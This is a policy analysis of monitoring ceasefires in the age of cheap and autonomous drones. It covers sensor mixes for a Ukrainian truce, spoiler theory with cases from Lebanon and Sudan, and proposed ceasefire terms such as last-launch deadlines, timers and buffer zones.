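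The most direct problem with using sensors to monitor a truce is that they are less risky to attack than people. A soldier who would never fire at a patrol may fire at its equipment, because killing a monitor can cause an international crisis, while shooting down the monitor's drone mostly costs money.

Sensors also give the parties a reason to test what the monitors can see. A commander might fire a few shots at night and see whether they appear in the mission's next report. GCSP adds that an attack on the equipment can test the monitors' reactions and resolve.

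Video can make older monitoring methods look less convincing. If monitors have footage of some violations, a party may deny responsibility for those that a patrol only saw or heard. Adding cameras in some places could therefore weaken reports from places that have none.

Finally, monitoring may make the parties better at fighting. An army that learns to jam or evade a monitoring drone also gets practice at countering its enemy's drones. The information monitors collect could also be valuable to the parties. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, many of the SMM's Russian monitors were suspected of spying.

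The interviews are good evidence that these things can happen, but they do not show how often. Monitors know when someone has shot their camera, but they usually have to infer why. Some attacks on cameras may have replaced attacks on people, which would be an improvement. The parties faced no set penalty for attacking equipment, so the case does not show whether one would have reduced the attacks.

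### Watching a line of 3,300 km

A new ceasefire in Ukraine would be much harder to monitor than the old one. Charap and colleagues measure the line between the two militaries at about 3,300 km. The front makes up about 1,100 km, and most of the rest is Ukraine's border with Russia and Belarus. GCSP plans mainly for the front and a buffer zone 15 km wide.

Charap and colleagues estimated how many people it would take to watch the whole line by applying the staffing ratios of earlier missions. The UN force in Cyprus began with about 67 peacekeepers per kilometre, which would mean 220,000 in Ukraine, double the number of UN peacekeepers in the world. The force in Lebanon after the 2006 war had about 125 per kilometre, which would mean 412,500. A calculation based on a UN mission in Croatia gives about 330,000, the figure they use in their summary.

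They warn that these figures could be drastic overestimates, partly because peacekeepers do more than monitor. The SMM had almost 700 monitors for a front of less than 500 km, and the same ratio would put only about 4,600 on a 3,300 km front. The SMM was not a success, so 4,600 is no more reliable a target than 330,000. But the gap shows how much the number depends on whether the mission is meant to observe violations or physically stand between the armies.

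To keep the number of people down, Charap and colleagues propose a different mix of sensors for each part of the line.

| Part of the line | Main sensors | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forested northern border | Tethered balloons with cameras, satellites | Spot troops gathering for an invasion |
| Open steppe in the east | Long-range drones, smaller drones, radars on balloons | Watch day and night, inspect minefields, trace fire |
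| Towns | Fixed cameras, acoustic sensors, balloons | Watch trouble spots with fewer drones over residents |
| Dnipro river | Long-range drones, balloons, buoys, uncrewed boats | Mark the boundary and record crossings |
| Black Sea coast | Balloons, buoys, uncrewed boats, long-range drones when needed | Detect intrusions and attacks on shipping |

Balloons are useful because they can stay up for long periods and are clearly not weapons. They could also carry the counter-battery radars that the SMM lacked, since an attack on a balloon would not kill a crew. But bad weather can ground them, and they are easy to hit.

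GCSP suggests adding instruments that pick up small vibrations in the ground and air, like those scientists already use to detect nuclear tests. These could provide basic monitoring of explosions across the whole war zone, including places without cameras. Both proposals keep human monitors to investigate incidents, talk to residents and deal with the two armies.

Russia and Ukraine already watch each other closely with their own drones and satellites, so a monitoring mission would rarely tell them anything they could not find out themselves. Its value would come from giving both sides and other governments a source of information that neither army controls.

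So many sensors would produce more data than people could examine, so Charap and colleagues recommend a central office where AI picks out suspicious events. They warn that such software both misses violations and raises false alarms. Suppose it checks 10,000 moving objects a day, of which 20 are violations. If it catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, staff receive 19 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Stricter settings could cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.1%, but if the software then caught only half of the violations, it would miss 10 a day.

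Nobody has run a system like this along such a long line. GCSP recommends trying the technology in local ceasefires first, which would at least show how often it raises false alarms.

### When the launcher fits in a van

The SMM spent much of its effort on heavy weapons. A howitzer is difficult to hide for long, and once an army has put its howitzers in a storage site, monitors can visit and count them. An FPV drone fits in a rucksack, and one person can launch it from a yard or a window. Larger drones can travel in ordinary vehicles, and Ukraine hid 117 of them on lorries in 2025. Drones are hard to find because of their size, whether a pilot or a computer guides them.

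Random inspections can find large hidden stocks but may miss small ones. If 50 of the 10,000 garages, barns and lorries in an area contained launchers, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding even one launcher. If 500 contained launchers, the chance would be more than 99%. Inspections could make it risky to prepare a huge surprise attack, but they could not show that an area was free of drones. They would work only if inspectors could go anywhere without giving notice.

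Charap and colleagues point out that soldiers can hardly tell the monitors' drones from the enemy's, either by eye or on radar. After years of attacks, both armies treat any drone as a threat, so they are likely to keep jamming drones and shooting at them at the start of a truce. The mission could announce its flights in advance. GCSP also recommends distinctive colours, lights and transponders, though an attacker could copy the colours and lights.

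A digital signature would be harder to copy. GCSP describes a suggestion that every authorised drone transmit a unique, rapidly changing code that both parties could check against a shared register. A drone without a valid code would set off an alarm. The code would help only after a radar, camera or other sensor had found the drone, because an unauthorised drone might transmit nothing.

Autonomous weapons widen this gap. GCSP also proposes radio receivers along the edge of the buffer zone to pick up unauthorised transmissions, and jammers to cut an intruder's control link. Neither would work against a fully autonomous drone that has no link, like those in the Zaporizhzhia strike. GCSP notes that drones on fibre-optic cables are already immune to jamming. Monitors would have to rely on radar, cameras and sound to find such drones, and on nets, guns or interceptors to stop them.

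Monitors might start using some of the same technology as autonomous weapons. Charap and colleagues suggest giving them drones that navigate by comparing live video with stored maps, so that jamming does not bring them down. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia strike also carried stored images of the terrain, so an inspector could not tell from this kind of navigation software whether a drone was a weapon.

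An autonomous air-defence gun could also shoot down a monitoring drone without anyone deciding to. Its owner could program it to spare drones that transmit a valid code, but it could then violate the truce by shooting down a drone whose transmitter had broken. This is an inference, since no monitoring mission has yet operated among such guns.

### What monitors can establish

With the proposed sensors, monitors should be able to record most large explosions, although they may need to visit the site to learn what exploded. They could also track many flights, especially of larger drones over open ground. Launches are harder to observe because a small drone may take off from behind a building and come into view kilometres away. Monitors can count stored weapons reliably if the parties declare their storage sites. GCSP suggests placing alarms around these sites to detect anything that moves in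 or out, but the alarms would not reveal undeclared weapons.

Monitors cannot reliably tell whether a weapon was piloted or operating autonomously. A drone that can switch between the two modes could look the same on radar and leave the same crater in either. Radio silence is only weak evidence of autonomy, since simpler drones can be silent too. If the onboard computer survives, investigators may find out what the drone was capable of, but not necessarily which mode it used on that flight.

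Monitors often don't need to know whether a drone was operating autonomously. If a truce bans all attacks, a drone strike breaks it whether a person or the drone selected the target. Under GCSP's proposal to keep the parties' drones out of the buffer zone, or at least above an agreed altitude, monitors would only have to establish that an unauthorised drone was there.

Monitors who have to explain a strike need to know whether the weapon was piloted or autonomous. A piloted attack on a clearly visible bus suggests that somebody chose to hit it, while an autonomous weapon may have mistaken the bus for an army lorry. The distinction also matters if the ceasefire terms allow piloted drones but forbid autonomous ones. If the strike was caused by a fault in software that other weapons share, more strikes could follow.

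Inspectors could examine a drone's software before a truce and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A matching fingerprint at a later visit would show that the drone was carrying the approved program at that time. But the owner could have run other software between visits, and Altmann and Sauer warn that an owner can change software within minutes. If the approved program had more than one mode, the fingerprint also would not show which one was in use.

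A sealed log, like Altmann and Sauer's "glass box", could record when someone activated the weapon, which mode it was in and whether a person approved the target. The weapon's computer would immediately send a digital fingerprint of that record to a trusted body. If the owner later changed even one entry, the record would no longer match the fingerprint.

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody altered the log afterwards, but not that the log was true or complete when it was written. The owner could tamper with the equipment that writes the log, or attack with a drone that has no log. A one-way drone destroys its log when it explodes unless it transmits the contents first, but transmitting requires a working link and makes the drone easier to detect. The launch equipment could instead record the settings the crew loaded. This would suit a drone with no link, because nobody can change its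 instructions after take-off, but it would not show what the software did near the target.

No monitors are known to have tested a sealed log during a truce. The digital codes that GCSP describes are also only a suggestion, and they would identify a drone but not the mode it was in. For now, if a government blames a deadly strike on a fault in an autonomous weapon, monitors may be able to confirm where the drone came from and what it hit, but not whether a fault caused the strike.

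## Do armed groups and outside states gain power to wreck a truce?

Even when two governments both want a truce, an armed group left out of the talks or a foreign state that wants the war to continue may wreck it with an attack. Few of these spoilers could restart a war alone, so they usually need the victim to abandon the truce in response. Cheap drones let more groups attack, but they may also change what the victim concludes from an attack.

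### Who counts as a spoiler

The political scientist Stephen Stedman introduced the idea of a spoiler in a 1997 article. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000), a later version of the article, defines a spoiler as a leader or party that sees a coming peace as a danger to its power, beliefs or interests and uses violence to stop it. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the 1992 election result and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died.

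Savimbi was an inside spoiler because his movement, UNITA, had signed the peace agreement. Inside spoilers tend to cheat quietly and comply just enough to look sincere. Outside spoilers have no agreement to keep up the appearance of honoring, so they more often use open violence, such as assassinating moderates.

Stedman also distinguished spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as a share of power, and may stop if it gets it. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not settle for less. A greedy spoiler asks for more when the likely losses and risks are low and for less when they are high. If Stedman is right, cheap drones should affect greedy spoilers most, since they reduce the losses and risks of asking for more.

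Stedman thought that whether spoilers succeed depends largely on what outside "custodians" of the peace, such as the United Nations, do about them. But pressure on one spoiler can help another. In Rwanda, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless President Habyarimana carried out the peace agreement he had signed. The threat emboldened the extremists outside the agreement, who went on to commit genocide.

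Critics object that calling a group a "spoiler" assumes the peace process is good. Edward Newman and Oliver Richmond argue that an imposed or badly designed process can encourage spoiling, according to GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*. A group that attacks a truce may be fanatical, or it may have had good reason to reject the situation that the truce froze. Outsiders who assume the group is fanatical will look for ways to punish it, when changing the terms of the truce might work better.

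### How an attack destroys trust

Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter developed the best-known model of spoiling in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002). In their model, a government has made peace with a moderate partner, but extremists on the partner's side want the war to continue. The government doesn't know whether the partner intends to keep the peace and can't easily see how hard the partner is trying to control the extremists, so it judges the partner mainly by whether attacks happen.

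When the extremists attack, the government has to decide whether its partner could not stop them or chose not to. If it thinks the partner is weak, it learns little about the partner's intentions, because the attack would probably have happened whatever the partner wanted. If it thinks the partner is strong, the attack suggests that the partner let it happen. Extremists are therefore most likely to wreck a truce when the moderates on their own side look powerful.

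Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, apply this to the Israeli-Palestinian peace process of the 1990s. Hamas attacks coincided with the ratification and implementation of agreements. They were especially effective after Yasser Arafat won the 1996 Palestinian election, because Israelis saw that he was popular and powerful and concluded that he could have cracked down on Hamas but chose not to. This is only one conflict, and bombings might have turned Israeli voters against the process whatever they thought of Arafat.

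An example with invented numbers shows how much the partner's perceived strength matters. Suppose a government is 70% sure that its partner wants the truce, and will keep the truce as long as it is at least 50% sure. Attacks by extremists succeed 90% of the time if the partner doesn't want to stop them, but only 20% of the time if a strong partner tries to. By Bayes' rule, one successful attack lowers the government's confidence to 34% (0.7 × 0.2 / [0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9]), and the truce ends. If the partner is weak, and attacks succeed 80% of the time even when it tries to stop them, confidence falls only to 67% and the truce survives.

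A weak partner escapes suspicion but is less useful, because the government can believe everything it says and still expect more attacks. This raises e, the term in the compliance condition for the risk that a truce collapses even though both parties are complying.

### What a cheap drone changes

To stop a bombing or a raid, a government or movement often has to find the people, explosives and vehicles beforehand, and a strong one with good informers has some chance of doing so. Small drones are much harder to find, and even a strong truce partner that tries hard will miss many of them. Its claim that it could not stop an attack therefore becomes easier to believe.

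Suppose drones raise the extremists' success rate against a strong partner from 20% to 60%. The table shows how confident the government would be, after one successful attack and after three in a row, that its partner wants the truce.

| Partner and weapon | Attempts that succeed if the partner tries to stop them | Confidence after one attack | Confidence after three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partner, older weapons | 20% | 34% | 2% |
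| Strong partner, cheap drones | 60% | 61% | 41% |
| Weak partner, older weapons | 80% | 67% | 62% |

It takes three drone attacks to end this truce, compared with one attack using older weapons, because each drone attack does less damage to trust. Drones therefore help spoilers wreck the truce only if they allow more than about three times as many successful attacks. That is quite possible, since a group can buy several drones for the price of one car.

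An inside spoiler could also abuse this excuse by letting a drone team operate from its territory and plausibly claiming that nobody could have found it. To distinguish such a partner from one that really couldn't find the team, the government would need to see the partner's efforts directly, for example by checking arrests and seized drones. Kydd and Walter recommend third-party monitoring for much the same reason.

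The model assumes that the government knows which side the attackers came from. If several groups could have launched the drone, the government must first work out which one did, and it may blame a partner whose side had nothing to do with the attack.

### How often spoilers succeed

Statistical studies link attacks to failed peace, but they also suggest that most truces and agreements can survive spoilers. Michael Findley and Joseph Young studied terrorism in civil wars using a large database covering countries such as Angola, Bangladesh, Colombia and Iraq. According to American University's *Spoiling for a Fight*, they found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes, and that attacks after a lull in violence often lead to renewed war.

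Findley and Young did not try to establish why the groups attacked. When the Colombian government was negotiating with the FARC, a smaller rebel group, the ELN, stepped up its violence. Young, in *Terrorism, Spoilers, and the Barriers to Resolving Civil Wars*, suggests that the ELN wanted either to wreck the talks or to join them. Terrorism may also rise because a peace is already failing, which would make it more of a warning sign than a cause of the failure.

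In *Fighting Over Peace*, Andrew Reiter (2016) objects that earlier research concentrated on well-known cases where spoiling had occurred. He studied 300 civil-war peace agreements signed since the early 1990s and found that most faced no spoiling. When spoiling happened, its effects varied widely. In the 1990s, right-wing paramilitaries in Guatemala and El Salvador used violence against peace agreements with little effect, and both wars ended.

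Spoiling can strengthen an agreement. In Nepal, Maoist rebels withdrew from their 2006 peace agreement within months and threatened to go back to war. They rejoined after the government changed the electoral system, and became the largest party after the elections. *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers* (Nascimento, 2018), which reviews Reiter's book, reports his conclusion that spoiling is mainly a bargaining tool and seriously threatens agreements only in particular circumstances.

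The target of an attack also seems to matter. In *Spoiling the broth*, Arı, Abbs and Nelson (2025) combined data on peace negotiations in Africa with data on militias. The government and rebels were less likely to negotiate when militias attacked either side's forces, but mediated talks became more likely when militias attacked civilians, perhaps because the killings brought international pressure. In a doctoral dissertation, Matthew Moore similarly found that terrorism in general predicted that a civil war would start again, but attacks on civilians made this less likely.

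Weak groups have often attacked civilians partly because soldiers are hard to reach and shoot back. An FPV drone lets a small team hit an army vehicle from several kilometres away. If drones shift attacks from civilians to soldiers, fewer civilians might die in each attack, but the attacks could do more harm to negotiations. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which separates drone attacks from others.

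*Spoilers at the table*, a conference paper scheduled for January 2027, compares insurgent attacks on civilians across stages of negotiation. No type of agreement was reliably associated with fewer attacks. Partial agreements, the most common type, were associated with about 13% more violence, and renewals of pre-negotiation agreements with about 28% more. Some of the association may come from violence prompting agreements, since Clayton, Nygård and Rustad found that parties are more likely to accept a ceasefire when violence is already intense.

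Preventing peace is also easier than winning. Fortna's study of 104 cases of rebels in civil wars found that terrorism tends to prolong a war but rarely brings victory, according to Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015). A group that would lose power in peacetime may be content to prolong the war without winning it.

### Hezbollah's drones in southern Lebanon

A truce between Israel and Lebanon took effect in June 2026. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement, was not a party to it, and Israeli troops stayed in a strip of southern Lebanon about 10 km deep. On 29 July, the Israeli military accused Hezbollah of firing a drone at an Israeli vehicle in this strip and called it a "blatant violation", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Army Accuses Hezbollah of Truce Violation, Launching Drone in South Lebanon* (2026).

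*Hezbollah violated ceasefire with FPV drone strike on IDF force, military confirms* (Yehoshua, 2026) describes what appears to be the same attack. A piloted FPV drone hit an engineering vehicle but hurt nobody. The regional commander, Rafi Milo, did not respond at once. Israel's chief of staff reprimanded him and ordered an immediate strike on available Hezbollah targets after every such attack, with political guidance to follow. Later, with the prime minister's approval, Israel blew up a large underground Hezbollah command centre near Beaufort with about 700 tons of explosives.

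On 5 August, a bomb in a booby-trapped building seriously wounded four Israeli soldiers and killed two, the first to die since the truce began. The military wanted a forceful response, but the government refused, so the military carried out only limited strikes. Investigators did not yet know whether Hezbollah had planted the bomb before or after the truce started.

A day or two later, Hezbollah launched another FPV drone at Israeli troops, but it missed or did no damage. Milo ordered the military not to report the attack, and the military confirmed it only after the news site ynet asked.

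Israel's restraint is good evidence that a truce can survive drone attacks when leaders want it to. Israeli officials had no doubt about who had launched the drones, but the government refused to order a large strike even after two soldiers had died. However, the drones had not caused those deaths or any other casualties. If one had killed a dozen soldiers, the government would have found it harder to refuse.

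Milo's silence may also have protected the truce. In Kydd and Walter's model, an attack works partly by turning the public against the peace, and it cannot do that if the public never hears of it. Yehoshua does not explain why Milo kept the attack quiet. Milo may have wanted to avoid escalation, protect an operation still under way, or avoid another argument about how to respond. But Hezbollah may learn from the secrecy that it can get away with attacks that miss, and outsiders who count violations will record too few.

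The retaliation is harder to interpret. Israeli officials directly linked the demolition at Beaufort to the drone attack, but placing 700 tons of explosives underground takes a lot of preparation, so the army may well have planned to destroy the site anyway and used the attack as the occasion. If so, the demolition is better evidence of Israel's aims in southern Lebanon than of how it responds to drones.

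The chief of staff's order could deter Hezbollah by making punishment more certain. But if every drone launch brings an immediate strike, a Hezbollah unit acting without orders, or another Lebanese faction, can disrupt the truce whenever it likes by setting off an exchange of fire. Waiting for the government to decide gave Israel time to choose a smaller response.

It isn't clear that Hezbollah was trying to wreck the truce. Kydd and Walter classify its attacks on Israel as attrition, meaning an attempt to inflict enough harm on an occupier that it leaves, as Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000. The drones in summer 2026 hit or targeted soldiers inside the occupied strip, which fits attrition at least as well as spoiling. Attacks timed to coincide with negotiations would point towards spoiling, but a handful of incidents in under two weeks are too few to tell. Hezbollah could also argue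 that Israel's continued occupation and strikes had already damaged the truce. After an earlier truce, in November 2024, Israel struck Lebanon almost daily while Hezbollah largely held its fire.

Lebanon's government is the weak partner in this case. In August 2025 it told its army to draw up a plan to disarm Hezbollah, but few people thought the army could do so by force. The model therefore predicts, correctly, that a Hezbollah drone would not convince Israel that Beirut had betrayed it. But if Israel expects the Lebanese army to fail, it has a reason to keep its own troops in southern Lebanon and enforce the truce itself. Hezbollah can then attack those troops and cite their presence as a grievance.

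### Sudan and undeclared drone support

Outside states can wreck peace, though Stedman treated them mainly as its custodians. Ogutcu Fu's *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* covers 98 civil-war agreements signed from 1985 to 2004, of which 58 failed. Outside states had intervened in 38 of the 44 conflicts, and more than one had done so in 27. Agreements lasted longer when these states had better economic and political relations with the post-war government, and failed sooner when those relations varied widely from state to state.

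In the third year of an agreement, the estimated failure rate was 0.26 if the intervening states had no trade with the country and 0.07 if their average trade with it was $191 million. Trade may also grow because companies expect peace to last, so the figures do not prove that intervening states with trade ties keep the peace. Foreign sponsors were already involved in most civil wars long before cheap drones were available.

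Small Wars Journal's *Sabotage from Afar* (2026) argues that drones have made involvement by outside states cheaper and easier to deny. Its author, Zaid Al-Ali, has supported peace negotiations in the Middle East and North Africa for more than ten years. States used to send special forces on secret missions sparingly because the enemy could capture them. In 1985, Angola captured a South African special forces commander, and the international condemnation forced South Africa to reconsider its secret operations. The crew of a remotely piloted drone can be in another country, and the wreckage may not show who was flying it.

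Mediators often assume that the warring parties will negotiate once neither can win and both find the fighting unbearable. Al-Ali thinks undeclared drone support removes this pressure, and calls the result a "stalemate without the hurt". The local parties lose fewer soldiers and can hope that the next delivery will bring victory. Their foreign backers risk little money and no lives. The backers may refuse to join the talks, or attend without admitting what they want, so mediators cannot offer them anything in return for stopping.

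This support lowers L, the monthly benefit of peace. In the first example, peace was worth 10 a month to a party that stood to gain 40 from a violation. Suppose a foreign state replaces the party's losses so that peace is worth only 4 a month. The party's future loss from being caught then falls from 90 to 36. That is less than the 40 it stands to gain, so it would gain by breaking the truce even if it were certain to be caught.

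Sudan is Al-Ali's main example. Its civil war began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). *Sudan's drone war* (Bellini, 2026) describes how drones became the war's deadliest weapon against civilians. After the army drove it out of Khartoum, the RSF was more exposed to air attack, but drones let it strike air bases and keep fighting.

Al-Ali writes in Small Wars Journal that private contractors have flown drones in Sudan for the United Arab Emirates, and that an undeclared Turkish drone force supports the army from an air base in Egypt. Al-Ali gives no sources for either claim, and the UAE denies arming the RSF. If even part of this is true, it makes a truce harder to negotiate, because the UAE and Egypt, along with the United States and Saudi Arabia, proposed the humanitarian truce of 2025. The RSF said it accepted the proposal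 on 6 November, but the army did not, and drones were over army-held cities again the next day.

The argument about missing pressure is strongest for the foreign backers and weaker for the parties inside Sudan, where the war has destroyed cities and driven millions of people from their homes. The parties' leaders may suffer less than civilians do, but that was also true in many wars before drones.

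Drones can also push a party towards a settlement. Al-Ali notes that Turkey's air and drone strikes on the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) rose from about 400 in 2018 to more than 4,400 in 2024. In May 2025, the PKK announced that it would disband. Ethiopia's government obtained combat drones from abroad in 2021 to stop Tigrayan rebels, and the two sides signed a truce in November 2022. Politics also mattered, but in both cases the drones hurt one side far more than the other. The stalemate Al-Ali describes is more likely where both sides have sponsors that can match each other's deliveries, as appears to be true in Sudan.

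Al-Ali also worries about private companies that operate drones for armed groups. A company that earns money only while the war continues would have a reason to sabotage talks, and it would not answer to voters or an ally. No such company is known to have wrecked a truce.

### What autonomy would add

Nearly everything described so far is possible with remotely piloted drones. Al-Ali writes that many of the drones outside states use can operate fully autonomously and in swarms, but he offers no evidence that they have done so in Sudan. No armed group is known to have broken a truce with a fully autonomous weapon.

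Autonomy would help most where a group has more drones than pilots. It takes weeks of practice to fly an FPV drone well, and experienced pilots are hard to replace. Suppose a group has 60 drones and five pilots, and each flight takes 15 minutes. The pilots would need three hours to fly them all, and the defenders would be on alert after the first strike. Untrained helpers could release 60 autonomous drones at once. But the group would have to store all 60 before the attack, which gives a strong partner a better chance of finding them. If the partner doesn't find them, its claim that it could not stop the attack is less convincing than it would be after a single launch.

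Drones guided by fibre-optic cable and drones sent to fixed coordinates already work without a radio link that an enemy could jam, but cable-guided drones need a pilot and fixed coordinates are no use against a moving vehicle. With full autonomy, people with little training could hit moving targets despite jamming. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 used small commercial computers, so a group could buy similar hardware, but it would also need software that recognises targets reliably, which an outside state could supply on a memory card.

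Autonomy would help outside states hide their role by removing the control signal that investigators might trace and some of the contractors who might talk. Larger drones would still need runways, mechanics and deliveries of parts, all of which leave evidence. States can already get much of this concealment by giving small piloted drones to a local ally.

Some spoilers also have reasons to keep a human pilot. A group that uses violence to bargain, as Reiter found most spoilers do, needs to control how much damage it causes. In Lebanon, a drone strike on an empty vehicle is a warning that Israel can choose to ignore, but a drone that picks its own target and hits a bus full of soldiers might restart the war. Total spoilers, which no concession would satisfy, would not mind that risk, so fully autonomous weapons may appeal most to them.

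## Ceasefire terms for autonomous weapons

Negotiators can address some of these problems in the text of a ceasefire. Terms about weapons released before the truce are the easiest to keep, because both sides usually want to avoid an accidental collapse of the truce. Terms about who ordered a strike are harder to keep, because they require a party to help prove its own guilt.

### Before the truce hour

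Most ceasefires set a single time when the shooting must stop. For drones that nobody can recall, the text also needs a deadline for the last launch, earlier than the truce by at least the drones' maximum flight time.

A last-launch time also prevents an army from excusing a drone's late arrival by claiming that it was already on its way. If the drone can fly for at most five hours and the deadline is five hours before the truce, one that arrives an hour into the truce must have taken off after the deadline. An army could make the excuse plausible again by declaring that the drone flies for only three hours, which would move the deadline later, but its enemy will usually have collected enough wrecks to know that the declaration is false.

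No known ceasefire has set a last-launch time for drones. The armistice of 1918 shows why a delay between signing and the start of a truce does little without such a limit. Delegates signed the armistice soon after 5 a.m. on 11 November, to take effect at 11 a.m. Both armies kept firing in between, and about 2,700 men died that day.

Weapons left in place need a different ceasefire term, one that requires each side to tell the other where they are. The Korean armistice of 1953 gave commanders 72 hours to leave the demilitarised zone and report the hazards they knew of there, including minefields. They then had another 45 days to remove those hazards. The armistice has held for more than 70 years, but the zone is still heavily mined.

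The CCW's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) has a similar rule for land mines. When active hostilities end, each party must give the other its records of mines in areas it no longer controls. However, while one side's forces are on the other's territory, both may withhold records when their security requires it. A truce that left Russian troops in Ukraine would meet that condition, so both armies could keep their maps secret for as long as the truce lasted. Negotiators would have to close this gap, perhaps by requiring both armies to give their maps to a neutral mission, which would release each map only when somebody needed to enter the area it covered.

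### Timers and the mine rules

A timer that makes a weapon harmless protects people even if the maps are wrong. The oldest rule of this kind is in the Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines, as published by the U.S. State Department. It forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". It also requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

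The same idea would suit an armed underwater drone, which would disarm if it received no signal from its owner for an agreed period. That would have prevented the sinking in Leys's South China Sea scenario. But it would also let an enemy disarm the drone by jamming it, so a navy would probably accept only a long period, or a fixed date after which the drone disarms whether or not it is in contact.

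The Hague rules had large gaps. States whose mines did not meet the requirements only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the convention applied only if every country in the war had joined. Russia had not, so the convention did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on how states have applied the convention, concludes that it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, but that it did influence customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding.

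The 1996 protocol is much more exact. It covers anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, and others laid outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Of 10,000 mines that barely met this standard, 1,000 would still be live after 30 days and 10 after 120, so the back-up would have to disable 99% of those that failed to self-destruct.

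A ceasefire could copy the two mechanisms and the measurable failure rate, but 30 days is far too long for a weapon that moves or attacks at a distance. Negotiators could ask for a 24-hour limit, and monitors could test a sample of each declared type of weapon. The protocol has no inspectors and only requires its members to consult each other about problems.

A drone that lands beside a road and attacks passing vehicles by itself arguably fits the protocol's definition of a mine, which is a munition placed on or near the ground that a person or vehicle sets off by coming close. But the strict limits on failure rates cover only anti-personnel mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol excludes anti-ship mines.

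It is hard to judge how well these rules have worked. One clause let states delay applying the standard to older mines for up to nine years, and the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank records that Belarus made a declaration under it. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, yet Ukraine is now one of the most heavily mined countries in the world. That alone does not prove that either country broke the protocol, because the protocol allows long-lived mines in guarded areas and has weak rules on anti-vehicle mines.

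### What the 2026 treaty talks decided

The mines protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in 2026 the convention's members had a chance to start work on a similar protocol for autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a text.

Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), states should limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates, and how many attacks it makes on its own. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. The draft was meant to protect civilians in war, not to make truces hold, and it gave no specific time limit or failure rate.

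The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries agreed to the text. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress made but was a good enough basis for negotiations. The December 2025 draft therefore shows what negotiators considered, not what governments accepted.

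The decision on negotiations came in November, at a five-day conference in Geneva. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted the supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over the final days, with "protocol" becoming "instrument". At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 both had been removed.

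The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) both attribute the weak result to American and Russian opposition. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Any ceasefire signed soon will therefore need its own rules on timers and deactivation.

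### Where drones may fly and what they may do

The first Minsk agreements included a drone ban. The Trilateral Contact Group's *Memorandum on the implementation of the provisions of the Protocol* (2014) set up a ceasefire zone at least 30 km wide and barred military aircraft and "foreign" drones from flying along the line of contact there, except those of the OSCE monitors. The word "foreign" caused problems. The ban covered a Ukrainian drone over Ukrainian land only if it counted as a military aircraft, and treating a Russian drone in separatist hands as foreign required proof of where it came from.

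In July 2020 the negotiators replaced this with a simpler ban on all aircraft and drones belonging to either side, as part of a wider package to strengthen the truce. Violations fell sharply for several months, then rose again in 2021. The package also banned other things, including sniper fire, so the effect of the drone ban alone is unclear.

The same 2014 memorandum set withdrawal distances for artillery according to its range: 8 km for 120 mm mortars, 33 km for some 152 mm guns and 120 km for the longest-range rockets. The same approach could work for most FPV drones. For a one-way attack drone that flies 1,000 km, restricting where it may fly is more practical than restricting where it may be kept. Kemp (2025), in *Drawing a line*, proposes a buffer zone of up to 15 km closed to all drones except the monitors', and a separate agreement to keep cruise and intermediate-range missiles out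 of certain areas.

A truce could go further and bar armed drones from flying within 30 km of the line on either side. A drone flying at 100 km/h would take 36 minutes to cross this zone, and monitors would need only a radar track to establish a violation. An army could cheat by flying low or by launching from a van already inside the zone. Jamming could also push an honest operator's drone over the boundary, so a brief incursion should prompt a call between officers before any penalty.

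Limits on autonomous modes are harder to enforce, because monitors cannot tell which mode a drone was using. The CCW experts' working definition offers a partial solution. According to a United Nations transcript of their last day, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. If a truce banned weapons capable of operating autonomously from the zone, monitors would not have to prove what the software did on a particular flight. They would still need to find the hardware, and an owner could install the software after an inspection. The ban would also need an exception for declared defensive guns, such as the Ukrainian turret that tracks drones by itself.

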